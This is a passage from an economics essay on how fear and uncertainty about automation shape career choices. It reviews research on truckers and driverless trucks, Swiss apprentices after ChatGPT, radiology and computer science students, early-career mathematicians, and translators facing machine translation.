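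Salman therefore studied New York State, which had no such robotaxi service, and measured how many Facebook friendships linked each zip code to the places that did. The heavy-truck share of newly issued licenses fell by 0.23 percentage points, about 9 percent of its average, where these links were stronger by one standard deviation, a typical difference between zip codes. The share fell by 0.41 points among drivers aged 42 and under. He found no similar fall in licenses for buses and smaller trucks, and links to comparable places without robotaxis had no clear effect.

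Salman comes close to isolating the effect of beliefs, because people heard news about automation while trucking jobs stayed the same. But he cannot separate the effects of pessimism and uncertainty, because the news may have led people both to expect automation sooner and to feel more certain about when it would arrive.

The size of the national effect is also uncertain. Salman calculates that if the New York result held across the country, one standard deviation more exposure would mean about 180,000 fewer drivers. In his analysis of national employment data, the fall is only 1.2 percent, or about 24,000 of the roughly two million heavy-truck drivers. He suggests the national result is smaller because that data ends in 2021 and covers a broader group of drivers.

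Dread may also harm people who never change jobs. Salman found that after robotaxis launched in San Francisco, households headed by drivers and similar workers spent $2.60 a month more on alcohol and tobacco if they lived in places where residents had more friends near robotaxis. He interprets this 15 percent increase as a sign of anxiety.

### Forecasts, beliefs and trucks on the road

Truckers have heard alarming predictions for years. The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* warned that a rapid transition to autonomous vehicles would probably eliminate more than four million driving jobs. A report from Working Partnerships USA put the losses much lower, at up to 294,000 long-distance trucking jobs, and forecast perhaps even more new jobs in local driving and delivery, though with worse pay. Kevin Lang, an economist who co-wrote *Obsolescence Rents*, told NPR's Horowitz-Ghazi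 that self-driving trucks "have been five years away for a long time".

By late 2025 Aurora, a developer of self-driving systems, had five driverless trucks making regular deliveries and planned to deploy hundreds in 2026, Trucking Dive reported. By the middle of 2026 it had 25 trucks operating and still expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Its quarterly revenue had reached $2 million, against losses of about $270 million. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, reports that the freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-powered trucks. Aurora's production partner aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

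Aurora's rival Kodiak had ten driverless trucks working for an energy company in late 2025 but had not yet launched a driverless long-haul service, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. In September 2026, Kodiak said that its safety case for long-haul driving was 93 percent complete and that it would launch by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

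Trucking has passed the capability date on some highway routes but has not yet reached the adoption date. If each driverless truck can do the work of three drivers because it never has to sleep, a thousand new trucks a year would replace 3,000 drivers, or about 0.15 percent of the occupation. Production could grow much faster than that. Phenomenal World's *The Window of Opportunity in Trucking* (June 2026) predicts no meaningful deployment for at least five years or so. D'Agostino's *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 experts, concludes that people will have lasting roles in the industry.

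Many drivers were not convinced that driverless vehicles were close. In *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation*, Shoag, Strain and Veuger (2021) surveyed 123 truckers recruited at truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas in 2019. Around 44 percent were very or somewhat worried about driverless vehicles. Only 56 percent thought they would dominate the roads within the next fifty years, by which time nearly all of the drivers will have retired. The survey could not include people who had avoided trucking because they feared automation, so it probably understates how worried potential recruits are.

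The drivers most concerned about automation were also the most likely to plan further investment in trucking, for example by getting permission to carry hazardous materials. Shoag and colleagues explain this as competition for the jobs that remain. Suppose two drivers compete for one job worth 3 units, and extra credentials cost 1 unit. If neither gets the credentials, each has an even chance of the job, worth 1.5 on average. If only one does, that driver gets the job and gains 2 after paying for the credentials, while the other gets nothing. Each driver is therefore better off investing whatever the other does, so both invest and end up with an average of 0.5 instead of 1.5.

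Drivers who knew that community college was cheap did not show this pattern, so some of the others may have overestimated the cost of leaving. But only about a fifth of the 123 drivers were seeking extra credentials, so the finding rests on very few people. Staying can also be a reasonable gamble. Shoag and colleagues estimate that a younger driver's future earnings are worth 718,700 dollars today in trucking, 580,800 with a community college education and 461,700 with neither. For a driver with an even chance of keeping the trucking job, staying is worth an average of 590,200 dollars. After paying 5,000 dollars for credentials, that driver would still have about 4,000 dollars more than with college. A driver who was slightly more pessimistic about trucking would do better to choose college.

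### Other reasons for a shortage of drivers

In 2021 the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, reported a historic shortage of drivers, sharply rising pay and a high average age. All of this is consistent with workers dreading automation before it arrives, but NBER cautions that the pandemic could also have caused it.

Gord Magill, a trucker writing in American Compass, blames the driver shortage on the job itself. He says truckers' inflation-adjusted pay is half what it was in 1980, when Congress deregulated trucking. In his account, companies then competed on price by demanding more work for less money, so drivers kept quitting. He also describes leasing deals that leave drivers with the risks of owning a truck but little control, unpaid waits at loading docks, and mandatory devices that track drivers' hours. His essay is an opinion piece, but the high turnover began decades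 before driverless trucks were a realistic prospect, which weakens the case that they are the main cause of the shortage. An obsolescence rent should also raise pay, and real pay has fallen for a long time, though it might have fallen even further without one.

More recent causes have nothing to do with automation either. Phenomenal World points to a surge in freight, partly from the construction of data centers. Carriers turned down 14.3 percent of shippers' requests in February 2026, compared with an average of less than 5 percent from 2023 to 2025. The federal government has also stopped most foreign nationals from holding commercial licenses and tightened its enforcement of English-language rules. The carrier J.B. Hunt estimates that these measures will remove between 214,000 and 437,000 license holders from the workforce within two or three years. Even the low estimate is larger than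 Salman's 180,000. Using the 2026 rise in truckers' pay to measure dread would therefore greatly overestimate it.

Poor conditions and low pay should discourage a 50-year-old as much as a 35-year-old, so they don't easily explain the shift toward older recruits. The shift gives some support to dread of automation as an explanation. But Salman also notes that trucking is often a last resort for people who have lost other jobs. The United States had a severe recession between 2005 and 2018, which may have pushed more middle-aged men into trucking regardless of what they expected from automation.

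### Can fear bring the machines sooner?

Sarah O'Connor argued in the Financial Times in 2026 that fear of automation can create labor shortages, which then speed up automation. If she is right, an occupation could disappear early partly because people expected it to. Salman suggests the same loop in his paper but does not test it.

The teamsters' ages and Salman's license data both suggest that fear of automation keeps workers away. The evidence that the resulting shortage raises pay is weaker. The clearest modern estimate is the 3 percent pay rise over fourteen years in occupations at risk from computers, and the data on trucking are inconclusive. Higher pay also draws in older recruits, which limits the shortage.

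Finally, higher pay would have to speed up automation. This is plausible in general, because replacing a more expensive worker saves more money. But developers of driverless trucks seem to have been held back by having to show that the trucks are safe, get permission to run them and then build them, rather than by driver pay. Hirschbach agreed to buy 500 trucks from Aurora when Aurora had at most a few dozen on the road, so customers were already willing to buy more than it could supply. A shortage of drivers may matter more once the trucks are widely available and each carrier compares their cost with wages. It may also help developers raise money now. Magill says that they have promoted their trucks for years as the solution to the shortage.

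The teamsters' history also offers little support for the loop. Young men were avoiding the trade in the 1910s, but Cavounidis and colleagues attribute the rapid spread of trucks mainly to the war. In 1918, Scientific American guessed that the war had sped up adoption "perhaps by twenty years".

Even if the loop exists, it would not necessarily make the collapse certain. In the earlier example, fear raised the pay that entrants needed by 3,300 dollars. Suppose this makes machines more attractive and raises the hazard rate from 30 to 35 percent. Entrants then need about 54,000 dollars, which raises the hazard rate again, but by less. The hazard rate settles at about 36 percent and pay at about 54,100 dollars, and the average wait for the shock falls from 3.3 periods to 2.8. The hazard rate would have to respond to pay nearly three times as strongly as it does in this example for fear alone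 to make the collapse certain.

Researchers could test the argument by checking whether carriers order more driverless trucks in places where fear has most reduced the number of drivers. They could start with Salman's license data, but there are still too few driverless trucks to compare regions.

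## Choosing a career when the risk has no date

A truck driver who misjudges when driverless trucks will arrive may have wasted only a few weeks of training. Architects, doctors and programmers train for years, and many choose their field as teenagers. Not knowing when machines will take over the work can distort that choice in several ways.

### How an unknown date distorts the choice

People who don't know when machines will take over an occupation may enter one that is soon automated, or avoid one that goes on to thrive. Uncertainty also makes general training more attractive than specialized training. In the earlier example, $150,000 of specialized training raises pay by $20,000 a year until machines arrive, which is equally likely to happen in year 4 or year 30. Suppose a general degree costs the same and adds only $13,000 a year, but is useful in so many occupations that the extra pay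 lasts thirty years in either case. At a 5 percent discount rate, the degree gains the student about $52,000 and the specialized course gains an average of $41,600, so the degree is the better choice. But if machines arrive in year 30, the specialized course would have gained $160,750, which is $108,750 more than the degree. There is an even chance of that, so not knowing the date costs the student about $54,400 on average.

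*How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?* (Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2024) cites research showing that college enrollment rose as young people responded to industrial robots. A degree offers less obvious protection against AI, which is good at much of the reading and writing that graduates do.

Other students put off the choice by taking a year out or staying on for another degree. Waiting helps only if they learn something in the meantime about when automation might affect the work they are considering.

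Many people who avoid a threatened field choose the same alternatives. If thousands of students separately decide that electricians' jobs are safe from automation, electricians will earn less by the time those students qualify. Customers will gain part of what electricians lose, because they will pay less for the work. But some of the students would have been better at the work they gave up, and that loss has no offsetting gain.

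### Swiss apprentices after ChatGPT

About two-thirds of Swiss teenagers start an apprenticeship after compulsory school. They choose from around 240 occupations and train for three or four years. They begin looking about a year before they start, and companies begin signing contracts in October or November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, while many teenagers were deciding. In *This Time It's Different*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023) used records from the national apprenticeship website to count daily searches for each occupation between January 2021 and June 2023.

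Searches fell by about 8 percent on average after the release, after adjusting for the season, holidays and each occupation's usual popularity. They fell by 18 percent for routine mental work, such as office administration, but by only 3 percent for routine manual work. Searches for occupations that demand the most skill in the local language fell by about 15 percent. Searches generally fell least for the occupations that earlier researchers had considered most at risk of automation.

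The teenagers seem to have reacted to news about the future rather than to a worse job market, since the number of vacancies on the website did not change significantly and searches were not already falling in the weeks before the release. But ChatGPT made the future of office work look both worse and harder to predict, and we can't separate the two effects using the search data. Goller and colleagues attribute the general fall to uncertainty about which skills will last. That may be right, although a teenager who is unsure what to do might instead search more.

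The 8 percent figure is less solid than the millions of observations behind it suggest. Goller and colleagues allowed each calendar year its own average level of searches, and all of 2023 came after the release, so their estimate depends almost entirely on how December 2022 compared with the rest of 2022. They had only one earlier December to show what was normal. In their separate weekly estimates, the fall lasted at least ten weeks.

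They had no data on whether fewer searches led to fewer contracts. In an earlier study, Goller and Wolter found that when some occupations gained in reputation, searches rose, as did the number of contracts the following year. But a popular occupation can lose many searchers and still fill every place, and the number of places depends on employers.

Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation* reports that commercial office apprenticeships became significantly less popular in 2024, for the first time in six years. Martina Mousson, a political scientist at the institute that ran the survey, said it was still speculative to attribute the drop to AI. Switzerland had also reformed its commercial training in 2023, which may have put some people off.

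### What people would give up for safety

In 2023, Cattaneo and colleagues asked 5,952 adults in Switzerland to choose careers for an imagined 40-year-old son or daughter. Each person saw seven pairs of careers, which differed in salary, education, seniority and the risk (30, 45 or 60 percent) that technology could completely replace the occupation within ten years. By comparing how strongly risk and salary affected the choices, the researchers estimated that people would give up about 16,400 Swiss francs a year, or 19 percent of median pay, to lower the risk by 10 percentage points.

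That is a lot to pay to lower the risk by 10 percentage points. Suppose the child earns 100,000 francs a year and plans to retire at 65. Suppose also that if machines replace the occupation, they do so after five years on average, and the child never earns anything again. Lowering the risk from 45 to 35 percent then raises the expected number of paid years from 16 to 18. Even on these bleak assumptions, that justifies a pay cut of only about 11,000 francs a year. The respondents may have strongly disliked the risk itself or worried about more than lost pay. They may also have been less careful because the money was hypothetical.

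Imagined choices are useful because real jobs that differ in risk usually differ in many other ways too. But imagined choices are weaker evidence of how much people would actually sacrifice. When researchers ask people directly what they would pay for public goods such as nature conservation, the answers tend to be too high. Cattaneo and colleagues argue that people have more experience choosing jobs than valuing public goods, and cite a study of call center workers whose imagined choices closely matched their real ones.

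However, the experiment gave people the odds of automation, which nobody has when choosing a real career. It shows how much people dislike a higher chance of automation, but not how they behave when they don't know the chance, or what they would pay to learn when automation will happen.

In *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) asked a similar question of 7,285 Swiss adolescents aged about 15, many of whom were about to choose an occupation. The adolescents wanted 853 francs more a month, or 12.2 percent of median pay, to accept a 20-percentage-point higher risk that technology would replace the occupation within five years. Gschwendt and colleagues estimate that adults wanted 34 percent for the same increase in risk. They suggest that adolescents wanted less because they have longer to adjust and have invested less in their skills, but the two experiments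 differed in several ways, so the comparison is rough.

The adolescents were much less worried about working with AI than about losing their occupation to it. If the risk of replacement stayed the same, they would accept about 100 francs a month less for a job that used more AI, although they disliked jobs where AI helped with most of the tasks. They would also give up 639 francs a month for an occupation where employers encourage continuing education. They may see that education as protection, since people who keep learning can adapt more easily to automation.

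### Separating poor prospects from unclear ones

None of these experiments separates a field with poor prospects from one with unclear prospects. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, does this with a model of how people choose what to train for. Each field has an expected change in demand for its workers and a measure of how uncertain that change is. People judge a field by

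E[w] − (ρ/2) × σ².

Here w is the logarithm of future pay, E[w] is its expected value, σ² is its variance (how widely it might vary), and ρ is how much people dislike risk. Palazzo sets ρ at 2, so the deduction for risk equals the variance. If future pay could easily turn out 30 percent higher or lower than expected, σ is about 0.3 and people treat the field as if it paid 9 percent less. With Palazzo's other settings, a small field would then have about 5.6 percent fewer workers. Their scarcity would raise expected pay by about 2 percent, offsetting only part of the deduction.

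Crowding works in the opposite direction. When people expect demand for workers in a small field to grow, newcomers enter it and reduce the rise in pay by a little over a fifth.

Palazzo applied the model to 14 kinds of training in the United States. He took the change in expected demand from two editions of the government's ten-year employment projections, one from before ChatGPT and one from after. He measured uncertainty as the gap between an occupation's exposure score, which estimates how much of its work a technology could do, and how much of that work people already use AI for. Architecture had the largest gap. In the main simulation, its share of workers falls by 4 percent even though expected demand rises, because people avoid the uncertainty.

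Palazzo modeled what uncertainty could do and did not observe any students. He assumed an average deduction for risk of 10 percent, so his results can't be used to determine whether students care that much about risk. The gap is also a doubtful measure of uncertainty about dates. If everyone knew that architects' firms would adopt AI in 2040, the gap would be wide today, but nobody would be uncertain about the date. Finally, the deduction covers only dislike of risk, not the cost of training for the wrong field.

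### Radiology after Hinton's advice

Radiology is a cleaner case because work stayed plentiful after a famous warning about automation. If students had abandoned the field, fear of the future would have been a likely reason. When Hinton said in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, Ameya Kawthalkar was a third-year trainee. Not many radiologists took AI seriously at the time, recalls Kawthalkar, in *Should I have become a radiologist?*

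American medical students also kept applying to radiology. *Recent trends in diagnostic radiology application and match rates* (2026) reports that radiology residencies, the hospital posts in which doctors train for the specialty, became much more competitive between 2016 and 2018, then showed no consistent trend. The average number of applications also rose, especially from 2018 to 2023, though this may be because each student applied to more programs. In late 2024, the Radiological Society of North America's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* described student interest as a record.

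Programs have since attracted fewer applicants, in both 2025 and 2026, even though they offered more positions each year, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) and *Match Day 2026* (2026). Students may have become more worried about AI as it improved, but specialties also go in and out of fashion. In a recent survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents, reported by RT Medical, 13 percent ranked radiology first. Only 2.5 percent called AI extremely influential in their choice, while 57 percent reported a slight or moderate influence. The survey misses anyone who avoided medicine altogether, and some students may see AI as a reason to choose radiology.

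A medical student who followed Hinton's advice to avoid radiology and picked a lower-paid specialty has earned less than a radiologist would have every year since qualifying. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and their pay had risen by almost half in ten years, according to a magazine article summarized in Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. Radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, according to the same article, and AI models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital.

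RSNA, however, attributes the shortage of radiologists to early retirements, growing demand for scans and a lack of federal funding for residencies, so it would be wrong to blame Hinton for it. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* notes that residency positions grew by 33 percent between 2010 and 2025, while the number of practicing radiologists grew by only 12 percent. When funding limits the number of places, scaring off some applicants changes who becomes a radiologist more than how many people do, so the loss falls mainly on the students who stayed away.

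Today's students still don't know when automation might threaten their careers. Someone who starts training in radiology in 2026 may hope to practice into the 2060s, and the ten good years radiologists have had since Hinton's warning are weak evidence about the next forty.

### Fewer computer science students

Computer science is harder to interpret because the job market for graduates has already changed. Preliminary figures for fall 2026 show that enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026). Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6 percent, and health programs grew at every level. Because enrollment counts students in every year of a course, a 12 percent fall in one year implies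 either a much larger fall among new students or many existing students switching to other subjects.

Young programmers are already having trouble finding work. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, cites Stanford research on workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, fell by 19 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. Some economists suspect that companies are blaming AI for layoffs that were caused by overhiring during the pandemic, but students have reason to avoid the field in either case.

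Other causes have little to do with AI. A Clearinghouse researcher told Michigan Public (2026) that computer science had also lost international students while federal policies were disrupting student visas. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans alongside uncertainty about AI.

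Even a student who reacts to today's job market is making a forecast. A freshman who enrolled in 2026 will not need a full-time job until about 2030, so this year's layoffs matter to her mainly as a clue to the market then. If the layoffs are an after-effect of the pandemic, she may have avoided a field that is short of graduates when she finishes. Graduate students on short courses will be looking for work much sooner, so comparing the two groups could be informative. But visa and loan problems affect graduate students more, so the similar falls in enrollment in 2026 are not conclusive.

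For *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Farooqi, Pu and colleagues interviewed 25 students at the University of Toronto. Many worried that junior jobs were already disappearing. Students were hedging, some by adding a second major and others by planning to specialize in AI through graduate school. One student feared that so many people were moving into AI that it would become overcrowded too. When the researchers asked whether they had considered leaving their field because of AI, the average answer was 3.2 on a seven-point scale, a little below neutral. The sample was small, and it could not include people whom AI had already put off computer science.

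American students also seem to be moving to nearby subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse found in its fall 2025 data that they were choosing more applied, data-focused and health-related programs rather than leaving science and technology. Switching from computer science to data science is easier than starting again in an unrelated field, but it offers little protection if AI takes over both.

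### Mathematicians who may leave

AI's ability to do research mathematics improved unusually fast in 2026. In May, an AI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in October OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, but that it is not yet clear how far the trend will go. AI can already do a good deal of mathematical research, but it is much less clear whether or when universities will employ fewer mathematicians as a result.

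*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October. Almost 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Universities are unlikely to have changed their hiring much in so short a time, so most of this shift probably reflects expectations about the future.

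Some of the comments express uncertainty. One respondent thought it equally plausible that AI would raise or reduce demand for mathematicians. Another worried less about getting a permanent post than about what value a mathematician would bring to it in five or ten years. A third planned to carry on for now and change careers if necessary.

Others gave reasons that would remain even if they knew the exact date. They expected less funding, or feared that administrators would buy AI services instead of hiring young researchers. One might leave because they found working with AI as much as possible less enjoyable than the mathematics they were used to.

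Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating their survey as rigorous data. They distributed it through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents said only that they had become less likely to stay, which could mean that their chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 percent. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release.

### Retraining for hands-on work

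Some young people are leaving office careers for work that seems harder to automate. Yoder describes Keon Davis, a marketing student who watched ChatGPT take on tasks from his summer internship, such as writing outreach emails. Davis became a third-grade teacher instead. He had not lost a job to AI, so he was acting largely on a prediction.

Yoder notes that researchers have little data on how many others have done the same. Enrollment at Teach for America, which Davis joined, rose by 43 percent between 2022 and 2025. Another teacher training program, Teachers of Tomorrow, had 30 percent more applications in 2026 than in 2025. Its chief executive said many incoming trainees had feared that AI would eliminate their previous jobs, which suggests they left before it did. The number of registered apprentices aged 24 or under rose by 20 percent between 2022 and 2024, but the trades have other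 attractions. Many older tradespeople are retiring, and builders need workers for housing, solar installations and data centers.

Demand from data centers makes some of these moves riskier than they look. An accountant who retrains as an electrician to escape AI may end up wiring buildings for AI companies. If AI progress stalls, the accounting job could turn out to have been safe, while the construction boom that made electricians scarce could end.

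## Translation: separating fear of the future from falling work

Computer science students may be avoiding today's weak job market or the one they expect when they graduate. Translators' decisions have been ambiguous in the same way for much longer. Machines were already taking some of their work while people argued about when machines would take the rest, so a translator who left the profession might have done so because pay was already low or because they expected the occupation to end.

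The pay of the translators who remain can help distinguish fear of the future from falling work. If fear alone drives translators away, clients still want as much translation as before and have to pay more for it, as in the model of trucking. If machines are taking over the work, clients need fewer translators and pay falls.

### Seventy years of predictions

In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM used an IBM 701 computer to translate Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate important kinds of text within three to five years. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey recounts what followed in an essay for the foundation Convoco. A 1966 report to the US government, known as ALPAC, questioned whether machine translation was feasible, and research funding fell. Babel Fish offered free translation on the web in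 1997. Google Translate, which used statistical patterns from large collections of bilingual text, followed in 2006 and became a mobile app in 2010.

A representative of the American Translators Association told Michigan Public in 2024 that the industry had been speculating since 2006 about machines replacing translators. But the number of translators and interpreters in the United States grew by 49.4 percent between 2008 and 2018. In 2016, Google switched its translation software to neural networks, which write more fluently. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, official US forecasters still expected demand for translators to increase rapidly, partly because of the software's limitations, according to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021).

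By 2025, translators and language companies were using machine translation in more than half of their professional work, according to ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025). In China, software now handles nearly 30 percent of translation jobs alone, and people correct its output in about 40 percent more. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, gave these figures in a talk reported by 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*

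These predictions could mislead people in either direction. A student who gave up on translation in 2006 missed years of growing employment, while one who relied on the 2021 forecast would have finished a degree around 2025, when the market was shrinking.

### Jobs that never appeared

Llanos-Paredes and Frey examined 695 local labor markets in the United States after the Google Translate app came out in 2010. Translator employment did worse in places where people used Google Translate more. Frey estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged by 2023 than would have without it. The loss was easy to miss because these jobs never existed, so nobody was laid off from them.

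This local comparison helps to separate lost work from fear. Translators in Dallas and Denver read much the same predictions, so fear should have shrunk the profession in both cities. A larger effect where people used the software more suggests that the software was taking work. The comparison is imperfect because heavy local use may also have made translators more afraid, and clients can hire someone in another city. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, an outside influence on Google Translate use that should affect translators' jobs only through that use. They found the same relationship.

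Employment has since fallen outright. The FT's *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, after a marked fall in their numbers over the last five years. The data cover only employees, and freelancers have probably done worse. New translation projects advertised on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The drop in advertised projects is good evidence of displacement, because fear of the future might stop translators from looking for work but would not stop clients from advertising it.

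Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, followed individual freelancers on one large platform. They matched translators with similar freelancers in construction design, which ChatGPT had barely affected, and compared the six months up to October 2022 with January to October 2023. Relative to the designers, translators accepted 9 percent fewer translation jobs and earned almost 30 percent less from them. Web developers gained work over the same period. The percentages are rough because translators in the full sample took no translation jobs in about four-fifths of the monthly records.

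Some translators specialized to avoid competing with machine translation. *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* compares ordinary translation with "transcreation", which means adapting something like an advertisement to another culture. Google's neural translation system reduced demand for ordinary translation in 2016 and 2017 but had no detectable effect on transcreation. ChatGPT later reduced demand for both, and by more than Google's system had. A translator who moved into transcreation in 2017 because machines couldn't do it would have had about five years before ChatGPT arrived.

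### From translating to correcting

Many of the remaining jobs have changed. In post-editing, a person corrects a translation produced by software. The British agency RWS announced in 2017 that it was replacing more than 100 in-house translators with post-editors, according to a translator's essay published by the American Psychoanalytic Association. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) described post-editing as the industry's de facto standard.

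The journalist Sarah O'Connor interviewed translators for a book and summarizes the interviews in the FT newsletter. One large agency used to offer Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, $5 per minute of video, but it offered $1.50 for post-editing machine translations. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly pay. Mark Rawson, who works between Chinese and English, said that checking a machine's work properly is two or three times harder than translating, because he has to study the original and the machine's version together.

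Translators who do post-editing may also be helping to automate that work. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) notes that translation platforms collect more and more data from translators to improve automation. O'Connor has heard that more companies are now satisfied with the software's output and are dropping the human check.

### What falling pay shows

Translators clearly face worsening pay as well as fear of the future. In the United States, their pay relative to the average worker's peaked around 2010 and is now consistently below average for the first time. European freelancers and language companies told ELIS Research that prices started falling in 2023 and fell further in 2024. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), which profiles four translators, reports that typical rates for written translation in China have dropped from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters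 to 150–200 or less.

Agencies cut the rates they offered per minute of finished subtitles or per word of finished text. The fall in average pay therefore can't be due only to the best-paid translators leaving, which would lower the average even if nobody's rates changed.

The people leaving are also different from those who left threatened trades in the past. When trucks threatened the teamsters' jobs, young men avoided the trade and older men stayed in it. On the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied, experienced translators seemed more likely to leave than newer ones. Many experienced translators also told O'Connor that they refuse post-editing, and that less skilled people are doing it instead. These experienced translators seem to be rejecting the work as it is now, although some may have better alternatives.

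However, pay can fall even when fear is keeping people away. Suppose the loss of work alone would cut pay by 20 percent, while fear alone would raise it by 5 percent. Pay then falls by 16 percent, and the test detects only the loss of work.

Surveys suggest that fear is more common than loss. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a Society of Authors survey of 787 members in which 36 percent of translators said they had lost work to AI. Frey cites a 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which more than 75 percent feared that generative AI would reduce their income. Of the 654 freelancers who answered the ELIS survey, 23 percent were considering giving up freelance work. They blamed both lost income and worsening conditions, so the figure combines displacement with fear. ELIS Research warns that its data reflect the mood of the market as well as the facts.

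The share of language companies reporting that recruitment took more effort fell from 45 percent in the 2024 survey to 30 percent in 2025. If fear were shrinking the profession, companies should be finding it harder to recruit. ELIS Research concludes that recruiting is getting easier, though only about 7 percent of companies said it took less effort. Peng reports that the number of translators in China is still growing by 0.9 percent a year, even though the industry's output fell in 2025 by a measure that excludes technology companies selling AI translation.

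### Where people still do the work

Fear of the future might be easier to detect in the kinds of translation that machines have affected least. If clients there still need human translators but newcomers stay away, pay should rise.

Medical interpreting may be one example. A Chinese company owner whom 虎嗅网 calls Anna charged 3,500 yuan for a day of interpreting in 2017. She now specializes in medicine and earns up to 8,000 yuan a day working directly for clients. But she has moved into better-paid work, so the two prices are for different services. Another reason newcomers are scarce is that clients want interpreters with years of experience, and the cheap jobs where beginners used to gain it now pay very little.

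The evidence on legal translation is mixed. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* found in 2023 that legal and medical work still went to people, while services combining machines and people cost about 40 percent less than human translation. But a translator of legal, financial and academic texts told O'Connor that agencies in her field had cut rates per word by about half when they introduced post-editing. Clients may need a person to take responsibility for a contract but not to write the first draft.

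Peng said that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. This protects the literary translator's role more than the fee, since a publisher can pay someone to correct a machine draft. Routine commercial work has the least protection because mistakes usually matter less and clients care more about the price.

ELIS Research reports that companies specializing in interpreting and audiovisual work are thriving, but their freelancers may not be. Čermoch's subtitle rates fell by 70 percent. 虎嗅网 reports that automatic subtitles have reduced orders for interpreters in China by at least 20 percent, mostly at small and medium-sized events. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026) describes low pay and insecurity among interpreters in British public services, but it focuses on the outsourcing of their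 work, so low pay there is weak evidence of displacement by machines.

### Fewer students and a famous closure

In 2025 the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, home to one of the world's best-known translation schools, announced that it would end its in-person graduate programs in the summer of 2027. Its owner, Middlebury College, presented the decision as a financial one. 樊 reports that many people saw AI as the main cause. But the institute is also closing programs in subjects such as nuclear nonproliferation, which translation software does not threaten.

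In Europe, university staff told ELIS Research that student numbers fell in 2024 and that they expected further falls and budget cuts in 2025. The decline was mainly in bachelor's programs and was not yet fully visible in master's programs. Fear of the future could explain this pattern, because bachelor's students are further from needing a job, but so could a general loss of interest in languages.

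That loss of interest began long before ChatGPT. Enrollment in foreign languages at American colleges peaked in 2009, according to the Modern Language Association. Machine translation may still have contributed. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that improvements in machine translation reduced employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) also reports this result. The decline in language study is therefore not a completely separate cause.

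ELIS Research found that students who had interned were much more pessimistic about jobs than those who had not. Both groups had presumably heard the same predictions about AI, so the interns were probably reacting to what they saw at work.

Other universities are changing their courses instead of closing them. In 2017, 2022 and September 2026, the European Master's in Translation network revised its list of the skills translators need. *Competence Framework 2026* (Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues, 2026) cites language models as a reason for the latest revision but says human skill is still essential to good translation. In Britain, three professional bodies have urged universities to protect their language courses, according to ATC's *Universities hold the key to reversing the UK's language crisis*. All of these organizations have an interest in keeping courses open, though they may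 still be right.

### Which losses come from not knowing

Uncertainty did not cause most of the income losses among translators. Agencies would have cut their rates even if everyone had known in advance when automation would arrive. Companies' later staff cuts also resulted more from bad news about the market than from uncertainty. ELIS Research described the market in 2024 as holding its breath. A year later, 77 percent of language companies attributed the decline to structural changes in the industry, and only 14 percent expected business to return to normal. By then, 39 percent had reduced their staff and 11 percent had added staff.

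Uncertainty harmed the people who would have chosen differently if they had known when machines would reduce demand for translators. They include people who trained just before demand fell, moved into a specialty that machines could soon handle, or stayed out of translation while work was plentiful. Nobody has measured their losses. Someone who began translating in 2010 and had earned enough by 2022 to justify the training may have lost a great deal to machine translation without losing anything to uncertainty.

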